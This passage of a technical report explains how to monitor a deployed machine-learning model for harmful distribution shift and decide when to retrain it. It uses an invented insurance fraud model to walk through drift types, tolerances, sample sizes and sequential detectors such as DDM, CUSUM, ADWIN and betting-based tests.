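# When to retrain a deployed model: monitoring signals under distribution shift and what they show about robustness

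## What changes after deployment, and what robustness, resilience and generalisation mean

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. Many teams train a model once, measure its accuracy on examples kept out of training, and deploy it without later updates. But the cases change as customers, prices, laws and recording software change, and as people learn to evade the model. Distribution shift, often called "drift" in the literature, is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

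A deployed model can get worse quickly. Instacart, a grocery-delivery company, used a model to predict which products its shops would have in stock. *The Silent Problem* (Bennett, Balusu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% when shopping habits changed in March 2020. An empty shelf reveals this kind of error the same day. Other errors stay hidden for weeks, and that delay is much of the reason it is hard to decide when to retrain (to fit the model again on newer data).

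The example throughout is an invented insurer whose model flags incoming claims that look fraudulent. The model scores 1,000 claims a day, and at validation it was right on 90% of claims it had not seen in training. The insurer learns whether a claim was really fraudulent after 30 days. To get some answers sooner, auditors also pick 20 claims at random each day and determine immediately whether they are fraudulent. At any moment, about 30,000 scored claims are awaiting their 30-day outcomes, and auditors have checked 600 of them.

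### Risk, and four ways for the data to change

Write X for everything the insurer records about a claim (the amount, the kind of damage, the age of the policy, how the claimant filed it) and Y for the truth, fraudulent or honest. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The joint distribution of claims and fraud labels can be factored in two ways. The first multiplies the distribution of incoming claims by the probability of fraud given a claim's details. The second multiplies the overall rates of fraudulent and honest claims by the distribution of details within each group.

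A loss function ℓ measures how bad each decision of the model f is, and the model's risk is its expected loss over P(X,Y), R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X),Y)]. If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Suppose that 20% of claims are fraudulent (a deliberately high figure), and that the model catches 70% of the frauds and passes 95% of the honest claims. Out of 1,000 claims, it then gets 140 + 760 = 900 right, misses 60 frauds and wrongly flags 40 honest claimants, so its risk is 0.10. An insurer that loses more money on a missed fraud than on a needless investigation would assign a larger loss to missed frauds, and its risk could then rise while accuracy stayed the same.

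Below, risk always means expected loss. Standards bodies use the word differently. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3 that collects terms from the international AI standards, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", an effect that can be good.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose 80% of the insurer's claims concern cars, where the model is right 92% of the time, and 20% concern homes, where it is right 82% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 90%. The insurer then takes over a rival's home policies, and home claims similar to the existing ones rise to 60% of the total. Overall accuracy drops to 86% because the model now gets more home claims, even though its accuracy on each kind of claim hasn't changed.

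Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. In a recession the fraud rate doubles to 40%, but fraudulent and honest claims each look the same as before. Accuracy falls to 85%. Had the fraud rate halved instead, accuracy would have risen to 92.5% without any improvement in the model. When the rate doubles, the model also loses its calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. By Bayes' rule, a claim whose details used to imply a 50% chance of fraud now has about a 73% chance, but the model still outputs 50%.

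Strictly speaking, label shift therefore changes P(Y|X) too. The term "concept shift" (usually "concept drift") is best kept for changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes that a new fraud rate alone cannot explain. Suppose 50 claims a day are for cracked windscreens, all have been honest, and the model passes them all. A ring of garages then starts billing for windscreens that nobody replaced, and 40 of the 50 claims are now fraudulent, on forms that look just like the old ones. The model still passes them all, so its correct decisions fall from 900 a day to 860.

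A data fault changes the recorded data but not the world it describes. For example, a software update might make the claims system store amounts in cents, so that a claim for 400 euros reaches the model as 40,000. The remedy is to repair the software, because retraining on the faulty records would only fit the model to the error.

Authors do not use these names consistently, so it helps to check which factor of P(X,Y) an author means. Bennett and colleagues classify as "concept drift" the case of a skin-cancer detector that failed in summer because tanned skin differed from the skin in its training images. Under the definitions above, this is covariate shift, unless a tan also changes which lesions are cancerous. Their "data drift" includes changes in the relationships between variables, which is close to what most people would call concept drift.

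Any of these changes can be abrupt, gradual or recurring. The takeover of the rival's policies is abrupt and happens on a known date. The windscreen fraud might be gradual, if one garage tries it and others copy it over half a year. Claims for burst pipes recur each winter, so an insurer that compares January with a sample from July will find a "shift" every year. Bennett and colleagues illustrate abrupt change with New York's traffic collisions, which dropped almost overnight in March 2020, but they expect most drift to be slower and less obvious.

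### Large and harmless, small and harmful

Suppose the share of claims filed through a new phone app rises from 10% to 90%. All kinds of claimant switch to the app at the same rate, the accidents are the same, and the model's predictions don't depend on how a claim was filed. Nearly any comparison of new claims with old ones will show a large change, but the model's accuracy will stay at 90%.

Total variation distance gives an exact way to compare the app with the windscreen fraud. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1. The distance is 0.8 for the app, since the probability of "filed by app" rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and 0.04 for the windscreen fraud, since 40 claims in 1,000 have moved from honest to fraudulent. "The model is wrong" is also an event, so its probability cannot change by more than the total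 variation distance. When every error counts as 1, risk is the probability of error, so it cannot rise by more than that distance either. The windscreen fraud lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points, the maximum possible at its distance, while the app doesn't lower accuracy at all, although a drop of up to 80 points would fit within its limit.

So the size of a shift limits the harm it can do but is a poor guide to the harm it actually does. Another practical problem is that computing the distance requires outcomes as well as inputs. Measured on the claim forms alone, the distance for the windscreen fraud is zero, and no comparison of forms could reveal the fraud. The proof belongs with the methods for estimating accuracy without outcomes.

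A shift is harmful if it lowers performance by more than the operator tolerates. The windscreen fraud is harmful if the insurer's tolerance is below four points. The move to the app is harmless at any tolerance because it doesn't lower performance.

### Alarms and delays

Monitoring a model means computing a statistic from incoming data each day and comparing it with a threshold. An alarm occurs when the statistic crosses that threshold. Many statistics also require reference data, which is a fixed sample, usually from training or validation, to compare with the incoming data.

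A false alarm is one raised when no harmful shift is under way. An alarm about the phone app is therefore false, even though the inputs changed. A researcher trying to detect any change would count the same alarm as a success, so a published detection rate can be much less useful to the insurer than it seems.

Label delay and detection delay are easy to confuse. Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its true outcome, which is 30 days here. Detection delay is the time between the start of a harmful shift and the alarm. If the windscreen fraud starts at full strength on day 100, the first ordinary outcomes to reflect it arrive on day 130, by which time the model has passed 1,200 fraudulent windscreen claims. The auditors can catch some from day 100 onwards, but they check only 20 claims a day. They should expect 2 errors a day before the fraud and 2.8 after it, a difference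 too small to detect in a single day. The insurer can shorten the detection delay by making the threshold more sensitive, but this will cause more false alarms.

### Three words that the standards do not settle

Suppose the insurer notices the windscreen fraud on day 140, retrains the model and has accuracy back at 90% by day 150. Whether anything in this episode was robust depends on which definition of robustness is used.

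*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk management framework (AI 100-1) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "robustness or generalizability" as a single term for a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". NIST adds that a robust system should also minimise harm to people in unexpected settings. It took the core wording of the definition from a trustworthiness vocabulary published by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC, 2022). NIST is now revising the framework.

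Their separate standard for AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989:2022, is stricter and requires performance to hold up "under any circumstances", as quoted on the ISO/IEC working group's page. Taken literally, this rules out every useful model, including the insurer's, which fails on one ring of garages. ISO/IEC (2021), a technical report on neural networks, uses the same phrase, but its method for statistical testing defines a robustness property as a set of thresholds that chosen metrics must meet on chosen testing data. This narrower definition seems the only workable one. Calling a model robust is not very informative without naming the change it is robust to, since the claims model is robust to the phone app but not to the windscreen fraud.

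The definitions also disagree about which problems count. The 2021 report deals mainly with changes in the input data, though a note includes hardware failure in robustness. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (Bayram and Ahmed, 2024), a survey of research on keeping deployed models working, uses robustness for noisy, varying or hostile data and puts hardware failures and software bugs under resilience. In an older sense from software engineering, one of several listed in SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, robustness means functioning correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. That sense fits the data fault better than it fits any of the shifts.

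Definitions of resilience are even less consistent. NIST gives two within a few lines. It first calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected events or changes, or else keep its functions and degrade "safely and gracefully". It then defines resilience as the ability to return to normal after an adverse event. Withstanding change is hard to distinguish from robustness. ISO/IEC 22989 defines resilience only as recovery, and requires that recovery to be quick. The newest standard, from June 2026, is broader. It describes the resilience of systems as the capabilities to "avoid, withstand, and recover from adversity" (ISO/IEC, 2026), which includes most of robustness. Researchers who write about deployed models tend to separate the two terms more clearly. Bennett and colleagues call models robust if they maintain performance through a disruption and resilient if they return to it afterwards,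 and Bayram and Ahmed distinguish the terms in much the same way.

Generalisation has a narrow and a wide meaning. In the narrow sense, the usual starting point in machine learning, a model generalises if it does well on unseen data from the distribution it was trained on. The 2021 ISO/IEC report uses something close to this sense when it defines test data as samples for assessing the "generalization error" of a final model. By that standard, the insurer's 90% on unseen claims is good evidence of generalisation. NIST uses the wide sense, in which accuracy measures should hold beyond the training conditions. The same 90% is hardly evidence of that unless the unseen claims came from conditions not covered in training.

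In this report, generalisation means performance on data not seen in training, drawn from the training distribution unless stated otherwise. Robustness means maintaining performance when conditions change, *without changing the model*. Resilience is the ability of the whole system, including people, monitoring and retraining, to limit a loss of performance and recover from it.

By these definitions, the insurer's model generalised well but was not robust to the windscreen fraud. The system around it showed some resilience because accuracy recovered, but only after 50 days and about 2,000 missed frauds. These definitions exclude NIST's "withstand" sense of resilience, but they prevent a fragile model from being called robust just because it is retrained every week.

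### The order of work

For the insurer, deciding when to retrain comes down to five steps, and the order matters.

1. Set a tolerance. Someone has to say how much loss of accuracy, or of money, is too much. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, and without one the word "harmful" has no content.
2. Choose signals. The insurer has late outcomes for every claim, immediate audits for a few, and inputs and model scores for all of them at once. Each signal misses something.
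3. Find the cause of an alarm. A new fraud, a new mix of policies and a field in the wrong currency unit can all set off the same alarm.
4. Decide. Retraining costs money and needs outcomes that may not have arrived yet, and for a data fault it is the wrong remedy.
5. Check the retrained model against the old one before it takes over the 1,000 claims a day.

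## Deciding how much loss of accuracy is too much

Before the insurer can call the windscreen fraud harmful, it has to choose a baseline for comparison, a metric, the loss it will tolerate, the groups of claims it will check separately, and the period over which it averages. No accepted standard settles these choices. For the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of more than 200 people at three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. They list a lack of trusted guidelines for monitoring methods as a gap, and report calls for baselines and for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. One participant said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The report mostly concerns generative AI, and it records opinions without measuring how common each problem is.

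Monitoring plans are rare even in medicine, which has stricter rules than most fields. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review dates from 2021, so the share may have changed.

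### The choice of metric

Accuracy can make the insurer's model look better than it is. When 20% of claims are fraudulent, a model that passes every claim is right 80% of the time.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on the choice of metric. The model estimates the probability that a child will need a hospital bed, using what a triage nurse records when the child arrives. The data cover 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia between July 2018 and June 2024, about 20% of which ended in admission. The researchers trained the model on the first year of data and then replayed the next five years in order, as if the model were in use. They retrained nine versions at fixed intervals, from every week to every three years, and left a tenth unchanged.

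One of the two main metrics, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen child who was admitted to a ward had a higher score than a randomly chosen child who went home, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AMDBE (absolute mean daily bed error) is the average daily difference between the number of beds the model forecasts and the number needed, ignoring whether the forecast is too high or too low. Each day's forecast is the sum of the children's predicted probabilities of needing a bed, so three children with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 add up to 1.2 beds. Errors of 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 3 beds over four days give an AMDBE of 3 beds.

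The static model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, a drop that a hospital might well accept. Over the same period, its AMDBE rose from 2.73 to 10.6 beds, at a hospital that admits about 38 children a day from its emergency department. The model had begun to predict too few admissions, especially after COVID-19 spread widely in Western Australia in early 2022. AUROC is a poor measure of this kind of error because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every probability would halve the number of beds forecast but leave AUROC unchanged.

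| Retraining interval | Mean AUROC | Mean AMDBE (beds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| 2 weeks | 0.843 | 2.61 |
| 1 month | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| 2 months | 0.841 | 2.88 |
| 3 months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| 6 months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| 1 year | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| 2 years | 0.831 | 3.94 |
| 3 years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Retraining every three years matches weekly retraining on AUROC, but its bed error is more than twice as high. Accuracy wouldn't have shown the problem either, since it was 84.6% with weekly retraining and between 84.0% and 84.4% at intervals of six months to three years. The results for the longer intervals are somewhat less reliable. A three-year schedule allows only one retraining in a five-year simulation, so its result depends heavily on when that retraining occurs.

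Williams and colleagues recommend retraining at least monthly. They call monthly retraining "non-inferior" to weekly because the difference in bed error was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). But a claim of non-inferiority normally needs a tolerance set in advance, called a margin, for how much worse the alternative can be, and they give none. The difference was about 0.16 beds a day, which few hospital managers would notice.

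The bed errors also look too small for the stated definition. The weekly version had a Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0) of 0.113. With 187 children a day and independent errors from child to child, the daily bed error should have a standard deviation of about √(187 × 0.113) = 4.6 beds and an average size of about 3.7, but the published figure is 2.57. Perhaps the researchers averaged over- and underpredictions within each week before taking the absolute value, as the name "absolute mean" suggests. The comparison between versions would probably still hold, but the 10.6 would then measure a persistent bias rather than the typical error on a single day.

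Calibration also declined early in models that clinicians were using. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while the models and their decision thresholds stayed fixed. The calibration slope compares the spread of predicted risks with the spread that the outcomes support. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme. For a model that predicts which inpatients will deteriorate, AUROC fell from 0.82 at validation to 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 afterwards, while the slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71.

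Kopanitsa concludes that calibration tends to fail first. This fits three of the four systems, but in the fourth, which estimates risk from scans, AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79 while the calibration slope fell only from 1.03 to 0.89. He also found that the slope fell more when more inputs were missing and, in most of the systems, when data arrived later. Changes in patient demographics had little association with it. These are correlations from four anonymous systems in one organisation, so the effect sizes may differ elsewhere.

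The insurer should choose its metric according to how it uses the scores. Ranking would matter most if investigators took the 180 highest-scoring claims each day, and calibration would matter most if the finance department added up the probabilities to set money aside for fraud. But the model makes a yes-or-no decision, so accuracy is a reasonable start, as long as someone counts missed frauds and wrongly flagged customers separately.

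### Baseline and tolerance

The 90% measured at validation is an estimate. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) allows for this by raising an alarm only when a lower confidence bound on the current risk exceeds an upper bound on the baseline risk plus the tolerance. Hoeffding's inequality gives one such upper bound by adding √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the measured risk, where n is the number of validation cases and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 2,000 validation claims and δ = 2.5%, this adds 3 percentage points. Hoeffding's bound is conservative, and the normal approximation adds only 1.3 points, but either figure is large compared with a tolerance of a few points.

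The date of the baseline also matters. If the hospital in Kopanitsa's study had taken its baseline for the deterioration model from the first six months of use, it would have accepted a slope of 0.88 as normal. A baseline from validation avoids this but may not match live conditions. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a useful compromise at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Each new model first goes through a "silent trial", in which it makes predictions on live data but staff don't see them. The hospital can then measure performance before the predictions can affect treatment and therefore outcomes.

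Podkopaev and Ramdas give three ways to state a tolerance: an absolute rise in risk, a relative rise, or a fixed floor. For the insurer, whose model is now 90% accurate, a 3-point rise in the error rate, a 30% rise in the error rate, and a floor of 87% accuracy all set the same limit. If a later model reaches 94%, the absolute rule allows accuracy to fall to 91% and the relative rule to 92.2%, while the fixed floor still allows 87%. A fixed floor suits an operator with a minimum standard to meet, and the other two suit one that wants to know when a model has fallen below its own best accuracy.

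People still have to choose how much loss to accept. At the Toronto hospital, the clinical team might decide that a model needs adjusting when its sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) falls below a level the team has chosen. Kopanitsa's study shows calibration falling but cannot identify when the fall became harmful, because he did not ask clinicians what loss they would accept. For the insurer, a 3-point loss of accuracy means 30 more wrong decisions a day, or 900 by the time the first ordinary outcomes arrive. Whether that is too many depends on the costs of errors and of retraining, which a later section works out. Suppose for now that the insurer sets its limit at 3 points.

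### How many outcomes a test needs

A small tolerance is of little use if the insurer cannot tell a loss of that size from chance. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from its statistics handbook, gives the number of outcomes needed to detect a rise in an error rate from p₀ to p₁:

N = ((z₁₋α √(p₀(1−p₀)) + z₁₋β √(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₁−p₀))²

Here α is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and β is the chance of missing a real rise to p₁. A one-sided 5% test gives z₁₋α = 1.645, and 80% power (a 20% chance of a miss) gives z₁₋β = 0.842. To tell 87% accuracy from 90%, the insurer needs

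N = ((1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.336) / 0.03)² ≈ 670 outcomes.

At 20 audits a day, collecting 670 labels would take 34 days. Ordinary outcomes would supply that many from less than a day's claims, but only after the 30-day label delay. Detecting an accuracy loss half as large would take roughly four times as many labels.

| Loss of accuracy | Outcomes needed | Days using audits | Days using ordinary outcomes |
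|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5,730 | 287 | 36 |
| 2 points | 1,470 | 74 | 32 |
| 3 points | 670 | 34 | 31 |
| 4 points | 390 | 20 | 31 |
| 10 points | 70 | 4 | 31 |

So the audits reveal large losses sooner, the ordinary outcomes reveal small ones sooner, and the two take about the same time at the insurer's tolerance. These figures assume that the baseline is exactly 90%, that the full loss is present from the first day, and that the insurer tests only once. The next section covers the different calculation needed for repeated testing.

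Detecting some loss does not show that the loss exceeds the tolerance. With 670 outcomes, the test above raises an alarm at 80 errors, where 67 would be expected. A loss of 2 points, which the insurer tolerates, would set it off about half the time. Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm requires evidence that the risk is above the baseline plus the tolerance. For the windscreen fraud, this means distinguishing an error rate of 14% from one of 13%, which by the same formula takes about 7,140 outcomes, or nearly a year of audits. An insurer that wants few false alarms has to accept either a long wait or a tolerance well below the losses it most wants to catch.

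### Why the audits must be random

Spending the auditors' 20 checks on claims that look suspicious, as they might prefer, would bias the estimate of accuracy. Of the 180 claims the model flags each day, 40 are honest, so an audit of flagged claims alone would put the model's accuracy at 78%. Of the 820 it passes, 60 are fraudulent, so an audit of those alone would put it at 93%. An audit of flagged claims would also miss the windscreen fraud, because the model passes every one of those claims.

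Complaints are no substitute for measuring accuracy. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that automated requests for feedback tend to draw replies only from unhappy users. For the insurer, these are the honest customers it has wrongly flagged. A garage that got away with a false bill has no reason to reply, so complaints are unlikely to reveal the fraud that the model missed.

The mathematics of monitoring also relies on random selection. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on false alarms that holds however the data shift, provided the labelled cases are independent draws from the current data. The insurer can still give some claims a higher chance of an audit than others. For example, it could audit 10 randomly chosen flagged claims and 10 randomly chosen passed claims a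 day, then weight the two error rates by 18% and 82% respectively.

Random selection removes the bias, but the estimate is still noisy. Small labelled samples give wide confidence intervals (*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026). For one day's 20 audits, the 95% interval is roughly 13 points either side of the estimate.

### Averages and subgroups

Suppose the model's accuracy on home claims, a fifth of the total, falls from 82% to 72% while its accuracy on car claims rises from 92% to 94.5%. Overall accuracy stays at 90%, so a monitor that tracks only the average would not detect that the error rate on home claims had risen from 18% to 28%.

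The remedy is to set a baseline and a tolerance for each group that matters, but this leaves fewer audits per group. Only 4 of the 20 daily audits will concern homes. Detecting the 10-point fall takes about 102 home outcomes, or 26 days. Detecting a 3-point fall takes about 1,060, or nearly nine months, so the insurer usually has to accept a looser tolerance for a small group or audit more of its cases.

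Tracking a narrow group sometimes makes detection much easier. Windscreen claims get about one audit a day, and all of them used to be honest. Once the fraud begins, each audited windscreen claim has an 80% chance of being fraudulent, so two or three days of audits would probably be enough to raise suspicion, compared with 20 days for the overall average. However, this only works if someone has thought to track windscreen claims separately, and tracking many groups makes false alarms more likely. Testing 20 independent groups once each at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

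An operator can monitor only the groups that its records identify. The Toronto hospital breaks down its evaluations by sex, age, language, neighbourhood income and measures of deprivation, but its records don't include race or ethnicity. Williams and colleagues left out socioeconomic and racial data because they were forecasting beds, so their results don't show whether the static model performed worse for some socioeconomic or racial groups than for others.

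### The length of the window

The insurer also has to decide how many days to average over. A 7-day window contains 140 audits, so its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A 30-day window contains 600 audits, which reduces the standard error to 1.2 points. When Kopanitsa repeated his analysis with shorter windows, the results also became more variable, especially for the systems that made fewer predictions.

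But a long window dilutes a recent change. Ten days after the windscreen fraud starts, the expected loss is the full 4 points in a 7-day window, 1.3 points in a 30-day window and 0.4 in a 90-day one. As a compromise, the Toronto hospital uses a one-month window for its measures of shift in inputs and predictions, and recalculates them every night. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question. There is probably no single answer, because it depends on the number of outcomes and on how suddenly things go wrong.

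The longest window is the whole period since monitoring began. Podkopaev and Ramdas call the average over this window the running risk and use it for data that keep changing. If the insurer started monitoring on day 1 and the fraud began on day 100, the running error rate would not pass 13% until after day 400, by which time the model would have missed 12,000 fraudulent windscreen claims. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to avoid this delay by starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm as soon as any test raises one.

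## Testing for rising errors when true outcomes arrive

Every outcome the insurer receives, from an audit or after the 30-day delay, shows whether one of the model's decisions was right. An error counts as 1 and a correct decision as 0. The methods below test for a rise in the share of 1s.

The earlier sample sizes are for a single test on a date chosen in advance. But the insurer doesn't know when a fraud will begin, so it wants to check every day and act on the first good evidence.

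### Three classical detectors

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, compares the current error rate with the lowest one so far. After i outcomes, it computes the error rate pᵢ over all of them and the standard deviation sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i). It stores the values p_min and s_min from the point at which pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest, and then applies two rules:

- warning if pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2·s_min
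- alarm if pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3·s_min

Suppose the insurer's lowest error rate is 0.10, reached after 1,000 outcomes. The standard deviation is √(0.10 × 0.90/1,000) = 0.0095, which puts the warning at 0.119 and the alarm at 0.1285. The windscreen fraud then raises the error rate to 0.14. Because pᵢ averages all outcomes since the start, the 1,000 old ones keep it low, and pᵢ + sᵢ reaches 0.1285 only after about 1,160 new outcomes, or 58 days of audits. With 10,000 old outcomes it would take about 1,800 new ones, so the longer the model has worked well, the longer DDM takes to detect a rise in errors.

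DDM's main weakness is detecting slow changes. If the same fraud spreads evenly over half a year, DDM takes about 235 days of audits after the first false bill to raise the alarm.

CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician Ewan Page published in 1954, forgets good periods. It adds up the errors in excess of a reference rate k and never lets the total fall below zero:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with an alarm when gₜ ≥ h

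Here xₜ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. To detect a rise from 10% to 14%, the insurer might set k halfway, at 0.12. Each error then adds 0.88 to the total and each correct decision subtracts 0.12. At a 10% error rate the total tends to fall by 0.02 per outcome, so it stays near zero, while at 14% it tends to rise by 0.02. With h = 10, standard approximations suggest that detecting the windscreen fraud would take about 380 outcomes on average (19 days of audits), with one false alarm in roughly 7,200 outcomes (about a year of audits).

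CUSUM usually misses a lasting rise to a rate below k, such as 11.5%. That is no loss to an insurer that tolerates 13%. The greater risk is a poor baseline: if the true error rate was 11.3% from the beginning, false alarms will come much more often than once a year. The Page–Hinkley test avoids the need for a baseline by replacing k with the average of all errors so far, x̄ₜ, plus a small allowance a:

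mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + xₜ − x̄ₜ − a, with an alarm when mₜ − min(m₁, …, mₜ) ≥ h

The price is that a slow rise also raises x̄ₜ, so the test may never see much of an excess.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, keeps a window of recent outcomes and tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by at least ε, it drops the older part and reports a change. For parts with n₀ and n₁ outcomes, n in total, the rule is

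ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

and δ limits the chance of a wrong cut at any one step. With δ = 5%, a difference of 4 points requires about 8,850 outcomes on each side of the cut. The usual software replaces this formula with one that takes the variance of the errors into account, which brings the requirement down to about 4,200 on each side. That is still 210 days of audits, though only a little over four days of ordinary outcomes. Large changes are far easier: after 1,000 outcomes at 10%, a jump to 50% takes about 45 more.

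So ADWIN misses small rises in error when outcomes are scarce. Its original form also signals when error falls, which the insurer has no reason to act on.

### What the benchmarks show

Published comparisons do not consistently favor any one of these detectors. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran three detectors on one artificial data stream with gradual changes and varied only the model whose errors the detectors monitored. The models were naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier), a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as data arrive) and an adaptive version of the tree that can replace outdated branches.

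| Model | Detector | Outcomes between false alarms | Outcomes to detection | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |
| Adaptive tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |
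| Adaptive tree | CUSUM | 28,891 | 841 | 30% |
| Adaptive tree | DDM | 23,130 | 358 | 80% |

A common score for drift detectors divides the time between false alarms by the time to detection and multiplies the result by the share of changes detected. By this score, DDM ranks first with naive Bayes and last with the Hoeffding tree, where its false alarms are about 170 times as frequent.

Iovine and colleagues also object to how earlier benchmarks count alarms. If a detector sounds three times during the same fraud, some benchmarks ignore the last two alarms and others count them as false. Their benchmark labels them as repeats and credits a detector only for alarms within a fixed number of outcomes after the change. They tested ten detectors on 16 datasets this way. ADWIN detected the most changes and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM raised few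 false alarms but reacted slowly. Gradual changes were generally harder for all the detectors to detect, and no detector did best on every measure.

These rankings may not hold for the insurer's model. Iovine and colleagues ran all ten detectors with default settings, which they concede probably penalised some of them. Their benchmark also uses a simple model that keeps learning from a window of recent outcomes, so its error rate can recover by itself after a change. The insurer's model stays fixed and keeps making the same mistakes, which gives a slow detector more time to pick up the change.

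### Why a daily 5% test fails

Suppose the insurer ignores these detectors and tests each day, at the 5% level, whether the error rate has risen. If nothing changes, it should expect 0.05 × 365 ≈ 18 false alarms a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%. Overlapping windows make the false alarms cluster but don't change the average number of days with an alarm.

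Adding each day's data to one growing sample doesn't solve the problem. The average varies less as the sample grows, but the threshold also shrinks, and the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the average will eventually cross a threshold set at any fixed number of standard errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with streams of up to 1,000 outcomes and a conventional bound with a nominal 10% error rate. The bound was wrong about 10% of the time when they checked it once, but when they checked it repeatedly as data arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

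The standard fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among all the tests. If testing continues indefinitely, the shares must keep shrinking, for example to 6/(π²i²) of the 5% for test number i. With those shares, the insurer would need an excess of about 4.0 standard errors on day 30, compared with 1.6 for a single test. If each day's share were half the previous day's, it would need about 6.5. Corrections like these make poor use of the evidence because they ignore the overlap between one day's data and the next. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, they gave looser bounds than a betting-based method at every sample size.

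### Betting against the model

Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets, before each outcome, that the model's error rate is above 13%. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use this kind of bet to monitor deployed models. For the insurer's limit, the gambler's wealth M changes with each outcome as follows:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × (1 + λ(xₜ − 0.13))

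The stake is λ. With λ = 1, every error multiplies the wealth by 1.87 and every correct decision multiplies it by 0.87. If the error rate is 13%, the average multiplier is 0.13 × 1.87 + 0.87 × 0.87 = 1, so the game is fair. At any lower error rate, the gambler loses on average.

The insurer raises an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the chance of a false alarm it accepts. For α = 5%, that is 20 euros. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α as long as the error rate never exceeds 13%. If the gambler had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20 euros, she could stop there and finish with more than 1 euro on average, which is impossible in a game that is fair or worse. The insurer can therefore check after every outcome, for years, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

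The test requires few assumptions. The loss must be between 0 and 1, and the stake between 0 and 1/0.13 (about 7.7), so that wealth can't become negative. The gambler can change the stake before each bet, using only past outcomes. Outcomes needn't be independent, as long as the chance of an error, given everything that came before, stays at or below 13%.

Suppose the true error rate rises to 20%. With a stake of 1, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

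0.20 × ln(1.87) + 0.80 × ln(0.87) = 0.0138 per outcome.

An alarm requires ln(20) = 3.00, so it takes about 3.00/0.0138 ≈ 220 outcomes, or 11 days of audits.

The same stake fails for the windscreen fraud. At an error rate of 14% the wealth shrinks by about 3% per outcome, even though the model is over the limit. The gambler loses more from correct decisions than she gains from errors unless the error rate exceeds 18.2%. A smaller stake can detect smaller rises, but it takes longer over large ones:

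| Stake | Outcomes needed at 14% errors | At 16% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
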